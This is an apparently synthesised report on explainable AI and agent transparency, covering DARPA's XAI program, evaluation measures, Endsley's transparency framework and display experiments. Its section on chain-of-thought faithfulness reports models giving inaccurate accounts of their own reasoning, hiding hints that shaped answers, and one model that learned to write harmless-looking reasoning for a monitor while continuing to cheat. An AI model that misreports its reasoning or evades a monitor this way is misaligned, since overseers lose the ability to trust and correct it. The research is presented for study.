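A saliency map is a heat map laid over an input to show which parts influenced the output most. A common method calculates how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This requires access to the inside of the network, whereas LIME only needs its outputs. Raytheon BBN's team used a related method to highlight the regions of an image that influenced an answer. Oregon State investigated whether saliency could help explain agents that make a series of decisions, such as strategy game players.

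In the truck example, a saliency map might show a bright patch over the road. The analyst would learn where the classifier's evidence was, but not whether the road's color, texture or shape mattered. LIME has the same limitation, although it does give each patch a numerical weight.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Suppose the drone's software reports a truck whenever the probability of one exceeds 0.5. With the vehicle grayed out, the probability is 0.55 and the software still reports a truck. Graying out the road instead lowers the probability to 0.20, so the counterfactual explanation is that the software would not have reported a truck if the road had been hidden. Analysts may find this easier to use than a list of weights, because it concerns the decision they received.

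Counterfactuals also suit questions about actions. UCLA's system used causal diagrams to predict what would have happened if a robot had acted differently, which helps explain why it didn't do something else. Choosing which alternative to present is difficult because many changes could have reversed a decision, and an operator may learn little from one that would never happen in practice.

Other teams explained outputs through the training data. Rutgers selected examples to show a user, such as similar and dissimilar faces to justify labeling a face "angry". Carnegie Mellon worked on identifying the training data that most influenced an agent's choices, which could help an engineer find bad data but would be of little use to an operator during a mission.

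### An analyst's problem and an operator's problem

DARPA set the teams two kinds of problem. In data analytics, an analyst searches a huge collection of video, images and text, and software recommends items of interest. One of the program's examples was a video of two trucks being loaded. Because such software produces many false alarms, the analyst must decide which items to report and which to pursue. The software gives its explanation with the recommendation, in time to affect that decision.

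The autonomy problem had a different order of events. The systems follow policies learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the operator gets an explanation in the after-action review, when deciding what to delegate next. A diagram of this order appeared in the 2016 briefing, the 2017 update and Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, so the timing was a consistent part of the plan. In the 2016 briefing, DARPA also asked for explanations of high-level decisions that would mean something to the user, rather than explanations of low-level motor control.

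PARC's design shows how such a review might work. Its interface traced a drone's mission on a map and divided the flight path into segments that the system could explain. A second interface let users examine what the drone was good at and predict how it would perform on other missions. An operator might learn from the review that the drone handles open ground well but chooses poor routes through mountains, and then stop sending it there.

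Oregon State's tools were for acceptance testing, in which test pilots look for flaws in an agent's decisions. Carnegie Mellon wanted to explain agents that people observed "either online or from system logs", so at least one team had live use in mind. But the program's basic plan for autonomy did not require explanations to reach the operator in time to change the mission.

### Measuring whether an explanation helped

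Gunning and Aha argued that software alone can't measure how effective an explanation is, because that depends on how much the explanation helps a person. The program's framework had five kinds of measure.

User satisfaction is how clear and useful people find an explanation. It is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but people can be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them nothing. The IHMC team therefore separated satisfaction from "goodness", which researchers judge against criteria set in advance.

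Tests of the user's mental model measure whether people understand individual decisions and the system as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do or work out how to intervene. For example, researchers might show an operator a new map and ask which route the drone will take. Mueller and colleagues thought such prediction tasks were promising, especially when followed by interviews. They also distinguished local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover how a system works in general. LIME's weights for one photo are local, and an operator who sees only those may still predict badly on the next photo.

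Task performance is how well people do the job the system is meant to support. Trust assessment measures how well calibrated their trust is.

Correctability means helping users identify and correct the system's errors. The framework listed it as "extra credit", and the 2016 briefing qualified the aim of showing users how to correct mistakes with "perhaps". A team could therefore meet the program's main aims with a system that explained its mistakes but gave users no way to fix them.

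For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory and IHMC prepared a template for experiments with four conditions. People used the explainable system without its explanations, with all of them, or with only some of them. In the fourth condition, they used a leading conventional system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the explanations helped. Including the conventional system helps check whether the developers sacrificed too much accuracy to make the model explainable.

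The laboratory later developed a scoring system for experimental designs, including their tasks, participants and analysis. Mueller and colleagues had urged researchers in the field to report their methods as fully as experimental psychologists do, including the instructions given to participants. They also pointed out that many experiments implicitly leave participants to work out an explanation for themselves. A good result may then be due as much to the participants' effort as to the software.

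DARPA had hoped to predict some of these results, so it asked the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that would forecast how good and how effective an explanation would be. The team was supposed to check those forecasts against the results of the second phase. It could not do this, and instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation can change a user's mental model and how this affects performance and trust. These models helped researchers decide what to measure, but they couldn't predict which of two explanations would work better. Developers still had to test explanations on people, and about 12,700 people took part in the program's studies.

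### Explanations that sound right

None of the five measures directly tests faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Suppose the woodpecker classifier relied on the tree trunk in the background. A second network trained on people's descriptions of birds could still write a caption about the red spot on the crown. The caption would satisfy a birdwatcher, who would use the same feature, but it would mislead them about when the classifier will fail.

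One way to check an explanation is to change the feature it mentions. If the classifier is just as confident after someone paints over the red spot, the spot probably wasn't the reason.

LIME has some protection against this problem because it fits its weights to the classifier's behavior, and users can check the error of the fit. But two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a good fit is much stronger evidence about which parts of an input the classifier responds to than about how it combines them.

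*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should really depend on them, the explanation should include every critical factor, and the reasoning should be sound. An explanation can meet these conditions without describing every calculation. The soundness condition is questionable, since a model that reasons badly could give a faithful account of its bad reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues concede this but keep soundness as a condition because people usually want reasoning they can use.

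### Whether language models' written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. It looks like the kind of explanation DARPA wanted, in plain language and with no extra effort for the user. Since the program ended, many studies have examined whether the chain of thought is faithful to the process that produced the answer.

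The most direct evidence comes from looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network carried out addition, while another part worked more like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Another prompt gave the model a math problem with a suggested answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of the work, reports that the model settled on that answer first and then found steps that led to it.

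Such tracing takes a lot of work, so most studies use hints instead. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

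*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent to 89.9 percent, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so people who read only the answers would miss most of them. The exact figures are uncertain because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

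Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text has to leave things out, and what remains may still be accurate. When they reproduced the usual result, at least 80 percent of the relevant responses did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to those responses, such as replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the responses passed one of these tests.

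Each model also answered many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was nearly 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

This criticism of the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it does little to help users. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer normally sees one response, not the best of 16. If that response leaves out the factor that changed the answer, it misleads the user about the most important point, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

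Question difficulty seems to explain some of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it wrote. On a test made up largely of recall questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text gave any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity moved toward the answer at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS, the second model they tested, still showed a noticeable gap between the two on the hard questions, about half as large as on the easy ones.

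In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the text matters, the error should spread to the answer. With the small model Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school math, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that similarly found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

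Jia and Mu say their test shows whether the text affects the answer, not whether it matches the computation inside the network. They also see a problem with supervising a model by reading its reasoning. The text has little influence on the answer in easy tasks, so it reveals little. It has more influence in hard tasks, but an error can affect the answer before anyone has time to intervene.

Training a model directly on its written reasoning can backfire. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat on its tasks. Training a system to produce explanations that users rate highly could create a similar pressure.

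Despite these findings, many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought. In 21.7 percent, the method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 38 percent, but this was only 14 of 37 papers.

Barez and colleagues think the text is still worth reading, because it can reveal bad behavior even when it is incomplete and can help a person check an answer. They want developers who present it as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the results. The simplest check is to insert hints, but a model that mentions every hint may still leave out something else. Tools that examine the network's internal activity can provide stronger evidence, but they need a lot of computing power, don't scale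 well to the largest models and usually analyze an output after the model has produced it.

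## How transparency and explainability differ, and where they overlap

Researchers in both traditions want people to rely on a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Mica Endsley and the National Academies have each formally distinguished transparency from explainability. The distinction is a fair description of what the two fields usually produce, but it is less reliable for deciding whether a particular piece of information counts as transparency or explanation.

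### Endsley's distinction

Endsley was on a 2019 panel of human factors and AI researchers, and listed three differences between transparency and explainability in the panel's paper, the National Academies' *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*. Transparency supports decisions in real time. It is generally built into the operator's interface and stays on display. It also covers more of what an operator needs to know, such as the agent's current task, its next action and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. Endsley thought that explanation methods generally gave incomplete information, did not work in real time and often produced explanations that were vague and too complex.

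Suppose a car is driving itself toward roadworks. A display designed for transparency shows that the car can no longer detect the lane markings and may soon be unable to steer, so the driver takes the wheel. An explanation produced that evening might show that the steering software depends heavily on lane markings. The explanation comes too late to help at these roadworks, but the driver may switch the system off before the next ones.

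In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, a set of slides for the same conference, Endsley (2019) described explainability as "often backward looking", focused on why, and separate from the system's actions and outputs. According to the slides, an operator needs to understand what the agent knows about the situation, what it is doing, why, what it will do next, and the limits of its performance. Of these, explainability mostly addresses why.

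The National Academies report of 2022 links the distinction to situation awareness and mental models. Display transparency supports situation awareness by showing what the system is doing now. Explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact, which improves the person's mental model. The two affect each other, since someone who understands a system better will also make more sense of its display next time.

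The committee behind the report expected the relative importance of transparency and explainability to depend on time pressure. It thought that in fast military operations, people would rely mainly on the display when making decisions, and explanations would mostly prepare them for future missions. With enough time to read, both could affect the decision directly. The committee called this its opinion, not a research finding. The report is also not independent support for Endsley's view, because part of its definition of transparency comes from a 2003 work that Endsley co-wrote.

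Endsley's 2019 account contrasted transparency with explainability, but in its report the committee treated display transparency and explainability as two components of "system transparency". A contractor who promises "transparency" in the committee's broad sense has therefore promised both.

Endsley returned to the subject in a 2023 article, *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, and in a webinar. *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a summary of the webinar on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, describes display transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective". In a cockpit, for example, display transparency would show a pilot what the autopilot will do at the next waypoint, while explainable AI would help an investigator understand why it turned at the last one.

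### The traditions side by side

| | Agent transparency | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help an operator supervise an agent and step in when necessary | Help a user understand why a system produced an output and when to rely on it |
| Object | The agent in its situation: its state, plans, surroundings and limits | The model: how its inputs, training or structure led to an output |
| Audience | The operator on duty | Analysts, operators, testers and developers |
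| Timing | Continuously, during the task | Usually after the system has produced an output |
| Place | In the operator's main interface | Often in a separate tool or view |
| Test of success | Situation awareness, correct use, correct rejection and workload | Satisfaction, mental models, task performance, calibrated trust and faithfulness |

The last row describes what researchers in each field say they should measure, but their studies are often less demanding. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports that fewer than 1 percent of explainable AI studies test how well explanations work for people. DARPA's program was unusual because it did test this, with thousands of participants. Researchers can develop an explanation method and check how closely it imitates a classifier without showing an explanation to a user.

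A system can have either property without the other. The introduction to the National Academies panel paper mentions successful systems that used opaque algorithms but showed users enough of the surrounding situation to judge the proposed solution themselves. A dispatcher, for instance, can assess a suggested flight path by comparing it with storms and fuel on a map, without knowing how the software found it. Conversely, engineers might be able to explain every steering command a car issues while the driver's screen fails to show that automatic steering has switched off.

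### Where the contrast breaks down

Both traditions include giving reasons for what a system does. Level 2 of the SAT model covers the agent's reasoning, and an icon showing that a robot chose a route to save time gives a reason for that choice. The National Academies committee also included a system's "reasons, logic, or factors" in the information that operators need when the system's behavior affects their decisions. A program office therefore can't distinguish transparency from explainability by checking whether a feature gives reasons.

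Transparency and explainability also both cover a system's future behavior. DARPA's definition of explainable AI includes conveying how a system will behave in the future, so a method that explains only past behavior would meet only part of the program's aim. Counterfactual explanations can also help people predict what a system will do. Someone who learns that a drone would have turned back if the wind had been 10 knots stronger has a good idea of what it will do in tomorrow's storm.

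The word "after" also causes confusion. The National Academies report describes explanations as information that people generally receive after a decision or action, but it also allows for explaining a recommended course of action before a decision. These statements are consistent because an explanation can follow the agent's decision and precede the operator's. Suppose an agent chooses a plan at noon, displays its reasons one second later and waits 20 seconds for approval. The explanation comes after the agent's choice, but the operator can still use it to decide whether to approve the plan. DARPA's analysts were supposed to use explanations of recommended images and videos in the same way.

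An explanation can come before the person sees the decision. The committee noted that someone who expects a question may give the reasons first. For example, a navigation agent might display "bridge closed ahead" and then propose a detour. It has already chosen the detour, but the driver reads the reason first.

Designers decide where information appears, so they can put a short explanation on the operator's main display. Some researchers treat this as an ordinary part of transparency. In the 2021 talk, Chen, who led the development of SAT, listed DARPA's explainable AI program under "Transparency". Chen also grouped explainable AI projects with other research based on SAT, including an explainer for a fake news detector and an interface for an AI "junior cyber analyst". One of the challenges listed at the end of the talk was to generate "transparent/explainable content" in real time, which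 suggests that Chen saw little need for a firm boundary between transparency and explainability.

Some of the vocabulary is confusing even within one field. On the 2019 panel, Robert Hoffman of IHMC, which led the psychology work for DARPA, complained of "terminology abuse" in XAI. Researchers described heat maps as showing what a machine "pays attention to". They also used "interpretability" in a sense entirely different from its meaning in psychology. Hoffman also doubted that "transparency" was a good metaphor for neural networks and preferred "apparency", because a person can't understand something they can't see.

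The difference in object holds up better than the differences in timing and content. An operator supervising a vehicle needs information about the vehicle's situation, including facts that didn't affect its decision. An explanation of the model covers only what contributed to the output. If the software ignored a fuel leak when choosing a route, a faithful explanation of that choice won't include the leak, even though it may be the most important fact for the operator.

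### When operators can take the information in

Endsley's approach depends on operators having some attention left for the display. The human factors researcher Christopher Miller argued in 2021 that they often don't. Organizations frequently introduce automation because people have too much to do, so operators may need it most when they have the least time to study it. Miller therefore proposed giving operators much of the information at other times. According to the National Academies report, these include training, planning and briefings before a mission, or debriefings and after-action reviews afterward.

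A good plan can give an operator some of the information that a live display would. Suppose a crew agrees before takeoff that a drone will fly out for 40 minutes, search a valley for an hour and then return unless it has found a vehicle to follow. Fifty minutes into the flight, the operator knows what the drone should be doing, why it is there and when it should turn back, without looking at a screen. That covers the three SAT levels. But if a fuel leak has forced the drone back early, the operator will be wrong about all three until a message arrives. Even then, the message can be short because the drone only has to report what has changed from the plan.

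In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to a system for defending against small drones. They spread the information over training, briefing, the mission and debriefing. Training would cover the automation's purpose and design, and the briefing would cover how it approaches the task under the expected conditions. After the mission, operators would review what the automation did at different points and correct their understanding of it.

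Their example concerns which responses the operator may use against an incoming drone. At level 1, the system lists the actions currently allowed and prohibited. Level 2 adds the rule of engagement behind each permission or prohibition. At level 3, the system predicts how the permissions will change as the drone moves. An operator who has learned the rules in a briefing may need only the list during an attack.

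The existing system did not tell operators why an action was unavailable, and under certain conditions it could act against a drone by itself. Barber and colleagues warned that automatic actions could confuse operators who did not understand those conditions and make them lose trust in the system. A briefing could explain the conditions in advance, but operators would still need a live signal that the system had acted. In 2022 the work consisted of a design and a planned experiment, so it did not show how much information a briefing could replace.

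Endsley and the Air Force drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the growth of machine learning. Systems that keep learning can change after the operator's training, which makes the operator's mental model less accurate and live information more important. In the 2019 slides, Endsley pointed out that developers might update such systems daily, weekly or monthly. An operator trained on one version could misread the next. The National Academies committee wanted research on ways to tell people quickly how a system's behavior and reasoning had changed.

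The committee left the dispute open and recommended research on which information people need before, during and after different kinds of operations, and on whether systems should present it continuously, in sequence or on request. Much of the disagreement seems to disappear once the information is divided by how likely it is to change during a mission. Rules, purposes and known weaknesses seldom change, so they suit a briefing. A new obstacle or a change of plan has to be on the display because nobody knew about it at takeoff. Experiments are still needed to find out how much live information a busy operator can use before the effort of reading it outweighs the benefit.

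Researchers also disagree about explanations under time pressure. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey, calls explainability central to mutual understanding and trust in time-critical work. The National Academies committee expected operators to have little capacity for extensive explanations during such work. Both could be right if operators build their understanding through explanations beforehand and rely on a display they can read quickly when time is short.

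### Two frameworks that join the traditions

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) starts from DARPA's definition of explainable AI and organizes it by Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 explanations cover what a system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why it did so and what this means for its goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in another situation, and what would have to change to produce a different outcome.

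Sanneman and Shah's framework resembles SAT but also covers systems that don't plan or act, such as image classifiers. SAT puts an agent's goals at level 1, while their framework puts them at level 2 because goals help explain actions. It also adds counterfactuals to level 3. Sanneman and Shah call their approach human-centric because it begins with what people need to know, and describe SAT as agent-centric. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since the designers of a SAT display also need to study the operator's job.

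The XAI methods LIME and saliency maps belong mainly to level 2 of the framework, because they explain single outputs. SP-LIME, a related method, selects several LIME explanations to give a broader picture of a classifier. Sanneman and Shah thought this approach could be extended to support prediction, but might not work for very complex systems.

They also want XAI researchers to borrow human factors methods. Goal-directed task analysis would identify what each user needs to know, and a version of SAGAT would test whether the user had learned it. Their example is a rover searching for water on another planet. An engineer monitors the vehicle and needs to know about battery power and terrain, while a scientist monitors the research and needs to know how the rover classifies rocks. Researchers could pause a simulation and ask the engineer how much charge remains, how much the next trip will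 use and whether enough will be left for the work at the destination.

This test suits the rover better than a classifier that an analyst uses at a desk, because an analyst can look up facts instead of remembering them. The rover was also an illustration, not an experiment. For Sanneman and Shah, the final test is how well the whole team performs. They argue that a more accurate medical imaging system could still lead to worse diagnoses if it made errors harder for the doctor to notice.

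Their definition of an explanation is very broad, however. A battery reading counts as a level 1 explanation, although most people would call it information about the rover. This breadth makes it easier to plan everything a user needs within one framework, but it makes "explainable" less useful as a contract requirement, since an ordinary status screen could meet part of it.

Verhagen defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. In a search-and-rescue example, an agent that recommends searching the kitchen is transparent about its decision. If it adds that its sensors have detected two trapped people there, it also explains the decision, because the person no longer has to guess how the recommendation follows from what the agent perceives.

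Verhagen uses two other terms for the effect on the user. A system is interpretable if people can work out a meaning from what it discloses, and understandable if they know how the disclosed facts are connected. Someone who hears only about the kitchen might guess that there are people inside, or that there is a fire. A designer can build transparency and explainability into a system, but interpretability and understandability depend partly on what the user already knows and have to be measured.

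Verhagen therefore disagrees with Sanneman and Shah about labels. Verhagen would call their level 1 "transparency" and their level 2 "explainability". Their level 3 could be either, depending on whether the system only announces its next action or also gives the reason. Verhagen also wants systems to disclose and clarify more than their behavior, including their knowledge, design choices and intended users.

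The same information can therefore have a different label in each framework:

| Information about a robot | SAT | Sanneman and Shah | Verhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Level 1 | Level 1 | Transparency |
| Its current goal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Transparency |
| Why it chose an action | Level 2 | Level 2 | Explainability |
| What it plans to do next | Level 1 | Level 3 | Transparency |
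| What will probably happen | Level 3 | Level 3 | Transparency, or explainability if it includes reasons |
| What would have changed its choice | No specific place | Level 3 | Explainability |

Verhagen defines transparency and explainability without reference to time, so a live display that gives reasons is explainable, and a log that lists only a robot's actions is transparent even if someone reads it a week later. Endsley's criteria would suggest the opposite labels. Verhagen's distinction can also be hard to apply to pictures. If a map shows a robot's detour next to an area of enemy jamming, it discloses two facts, but most soldiers will see the jamming as the reason for the detour.

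Requirements are safest when they don't rely on either word. For example, "The display shows the reason for a route change within one second" is clear under all of these definitions.

### Six vehicles and 20 seconds

An invented example shows how the two kinds of information differ in use. A planning agent directs four drones and two ground robots that guard a base. An unknown truck turns toward the north gate. The agent recommends sending Drone 3, which is patrolling the east fence, although Drone 5 is closer. The operator has 20 seconds to approve the plan or choose another vehicle.

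The agent uses a learned model that gives each vehicle a suitability score from 0 to 100. Drone 3 scores 78, compared with an average of 50. A feature attribution, which credits each input with part of an output, divides the 28-point difference among the model's four inputs.

| Operator's question | SAT display | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What will change? | Drone 3 will leave the east fence for the north gate | No answer |
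| Why Drone 3? | It has a thermal camera, and Drone 5 is low on fuel | Camera +18, fuel +14, wind +5, distance −9 |
| What will happen? | It will arrive in 4 minutes, and the east fence will be unwatched for 11 | No answer |
| How certain is this? | Strong wind could delay arrival by 2 minutes | No answer |

Now suppose a guard has just radioed that someone is cutting the east fence, but the agent doesn't have this report. The SAT display shows that the plan would leave the fence unwatched, so the operator can keep Drone 3 there and send a ground robot to the gate. The attribution can't show this gap, even if it is perfectly faithful, because fence coverage isn't one of the model's inputs.

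If the thermal camera on Drone 3 is broken, both displays could help. An operator who knows about the fault can see that the recommendation depends on the camera and reject the recommendation. The attribution also shows that the camera contributed more than any other input, although the operator may not need this to decide.

The operator is most likely to ask why the agent didn't choose the closer drone, and the attribution for Drone 3 doesn't directly answer that question either. Sanneman and Shah cite research suggesting that people who want an explanation often have such an alternative in mind. The software could compare the attributions for Drones 3 and 5 and report the largest difference. Listing every attribution for all six vehicles would give the operator 24 numbers to read, with less than a second for each. A SAT display that showed every detail of every vehicle would be just as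 bad.

The attribution becomes more useful after the shift. An engineer who examines 300 recommendations might notice that wind often raises the ground robots' scores, even though it should hardly affect them. The model has probably learned a false pattern. The operator's display would not reveal this as long as the resulting plans looked sensible. Verhagen notes that feature attributions can help people find an agent's biases as well as predict what it will do.

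A designer can also use the attribution in the display. With a learned model, an attribution is one possible source for the statement that the agent chose Drone 3 for its camera. The display's level 2 information would then include an explanation in the XAI sense. The display would still need the arrival time and the gap in the patrol, and the designer would have to check that the attribution was faithful before showing it to someone with 20 seconds to decide.

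### Two interfaces and 100 recommendations

The choice of measure can determine which interface appears better. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and researchers test two interfaces. Interface X gives a fluent paragraph of reasons for each recommendation. Interface Y shows the plan, the expected result and what the agent doesn't know. The outcome is good when the user accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

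| | Interface X | Interface Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Good outcomes | 82 | 86 |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 good outcomes, so X adds only two and Y adds six. People using Y are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, as their higher d′ confirms. People using X mainly accept more recommendations, both right and wrong.

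Satisfaction ratings could still favor X. Suppose users rate each explanation out of 7 after deciding but before learning whether they were right. They give a 6 when they accept a recommendation and a 4 when the explanation fails to convince them. With X they accept 90 recommendations and reject 10, for an average rating of 5.8. With Y they accept 78 and reject 22, for an average of about 5.6. X scores higher because it persuades people more often, including 14 times when it shouldn't.

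Some evidence suggests that explanations can have this effect. The National Academies report cites studies in which explanations increased trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information. It also notes that using a profession's language and concepts can make an explanation more credible. An explanation that sounds as if an experienced pilot wrote it may persuade a pilot even if the software's weather assessment is wrong.

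The better interface also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With X, people wrongly accept 14 recommendations and wrongly reject 4. With Y, they wrongly accept 6 and wrongly reject 8. X therefore does less harm only if rejecting a right recommendation is more than twice as harmful as accepting a wrong one. That might be true of an alarm that tells a crew to evacuate, but probably not of an agent that recommends targets.

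The agent's reliability matters too. If it were right 95 times out of 100 and users accepted and rejected recommendations at the same rates as before, X would produce about 92 good outcomes and Y 89, while accepting every recommendation would produce 95. Even Y would then be worth using only if a wrong acceptance did nearly three times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

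## Experiments on transparent displays

Some of the clearest evidence for transparent displays comes from an experiment that Mercado and colleagues published in 2016. It used the IMPACT planning agent described earlier and tested how well people tell good advice from bad, as in the hypothetical comparison of interfaces X and Y.

### Two plans and three displays

Participants monitored the vehicles while four intelligence messages arrived, two of them relevant to the task. They then received a mission, and the agent offered two plans. It always recommended plan A, which was sometimes wrong because the agent lacked information. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, point out that real decision aids usually improve performance but can also give wrong advice because of something in the context.

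The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic, with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty. A wedge or vehicle icon turned semi-transparent, and a line of text gave the cause, such as the agent not knowing how fog would affect speed.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right choices overall | d′ |
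|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 |

The first two columns of results follow from the rates and gains that Bhaskara reports. The last two are calculated from them, and d′ is approximate because it uses group averages. With the basic display, people did slightly better than the 62.5 percent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Showing reasons raised correct use by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Showing uncertainty added only 2 points to correct use, but 14 to correct rejection. One likely explanation is that it helped people see where to look for a mistake. For example, someone who reads that the agent is unsure about fog knows which fact to compare with the messages.

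Workload ratings and response times did not differ between the displays. People trusted the agent's decisions more with the third display than with the first, and in this case their judgment was also better.

The supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of an agent that reports its reasons and uncertainty correctly. A real agent might be confident but wrong about the fog, and the third display would then not warn the operator.

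Stowers and colleagues ran a second IMPACT experiment, first reported in 2016, with three displays. The first gave the agent's reasons, the second added each plan's projected success, and the third also added the information the agent lacked and the assumptions it made instead. For example, the agent might not have data on how long a search would take and assume that the missing man would be found quickly. People accepted correct advice most often with the third display and least often with the first. They rated the second the most usable and the third the least. The 2016 report did not include the statistics needed to tell whether these differences were due to chance. In the fuller results, mentioned earlier, decisions improved but, unlike in Mercado's experiment, response times increased.

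Bhaskara and colleagues tested a similar agent, called the Recommender, in 2021. It proposed two search plans based on travel time, search time and fuel, and participants checked the plans against a set of criteria. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, decisions became more accurate as the agent became more transparent.

### When an extra fact doesn't help

Other experiments suggest that the benefits can stop or reverse. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy through a simulated town while also watching for threats and answering radio messages. With the simplest display, the agent only recommended a change of route. The second display added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also showed how old that information was, such as one hour.

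People accepted wrong recommendations less often when they saw the reason for them. When they also saw the age of the report, most of that benefit disappeared, and they no longer did reliably better than people who saw no reason. Wright's group thought the report's age created ambiguity, because an hour-old report of fog might still be correct and the display didn't help people decide whether it was. Bhaskara interprets the result as a sign that too much information can make people complacent. Both explanations remain possible because the experiment did not measure how people used the report's age.

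People made the fewest wrong acceptances with the display they rated least usable. Their trust was slightly lower with that display than with the fullest one. A program office that chose between these displays by questionnaire would probably have picked one with more wrong acceptances.

In a separate route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants tried to get a team of soldiers and a robot to their destination with enough fuel and battery power. They used less fuel when the display explained the routes, but saved less when it also predicted the effect on total resources. Battery use did not change. Participants spent longer at each checkpoint with either of these displays.

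Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, the robotic mule described earlier, and paused the simulation to ask SAGAT questions. Adding predicted outcomes improved people's answers about the robot's reasons and what would happen next. The display that also showed uncertainty did not differ reliably from any of the others, including the best one, so the result is only weak evidence that uncertainty information is harmful, although some people read it that way.

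Workload ratings stayed the same in that experiment too. But in another experiment with an autonomous squad member, people's eyes rested longer on the display as designers added symbols to it. People may be reading more without reporting more effort.

Most of these experiments gave people a recommendation along with the extra information, so it was hard to tell what effect the information had on its own. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, separates the two and finds that the extra information improved performance only when people also received a recommendation.

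In the theory behind SAT, transparency works by giving people a better understanding of the situation. If so, it should help them choose a vehicle even when no agent suggests one. The Australian result fits a narrower explanation, in which the information mainly helps people check advice. If that is right, designers can't expect the gains seen in Mercado's experiment from a display that shows more about the vehicles but recommends nothing.

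### Nuclear operators in a simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, who had to run the plant as well as understand its automation. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components. The transparent displays showed its activity next to the relevant equipment, and additional displays gave details about controllers and programs. The system also reported its activities aloud.

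With these displays, operators found the task less complex, responded faster to faults, detected more problems and achieved more of their goals. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

The third experiment used an agent that could start up the whole plant from cold. Separate displays showed which step the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Operators in the comparison condition had to work out what the agent was doing from the state of the plant. The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

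van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Both ideas are plausible. But Skraaning and Jamieson had changed the automation and the location of the information together, so the comparison can't show which change removed the benefit. Testing the plant-wide agent with its information built into the main displays would help to separate them.

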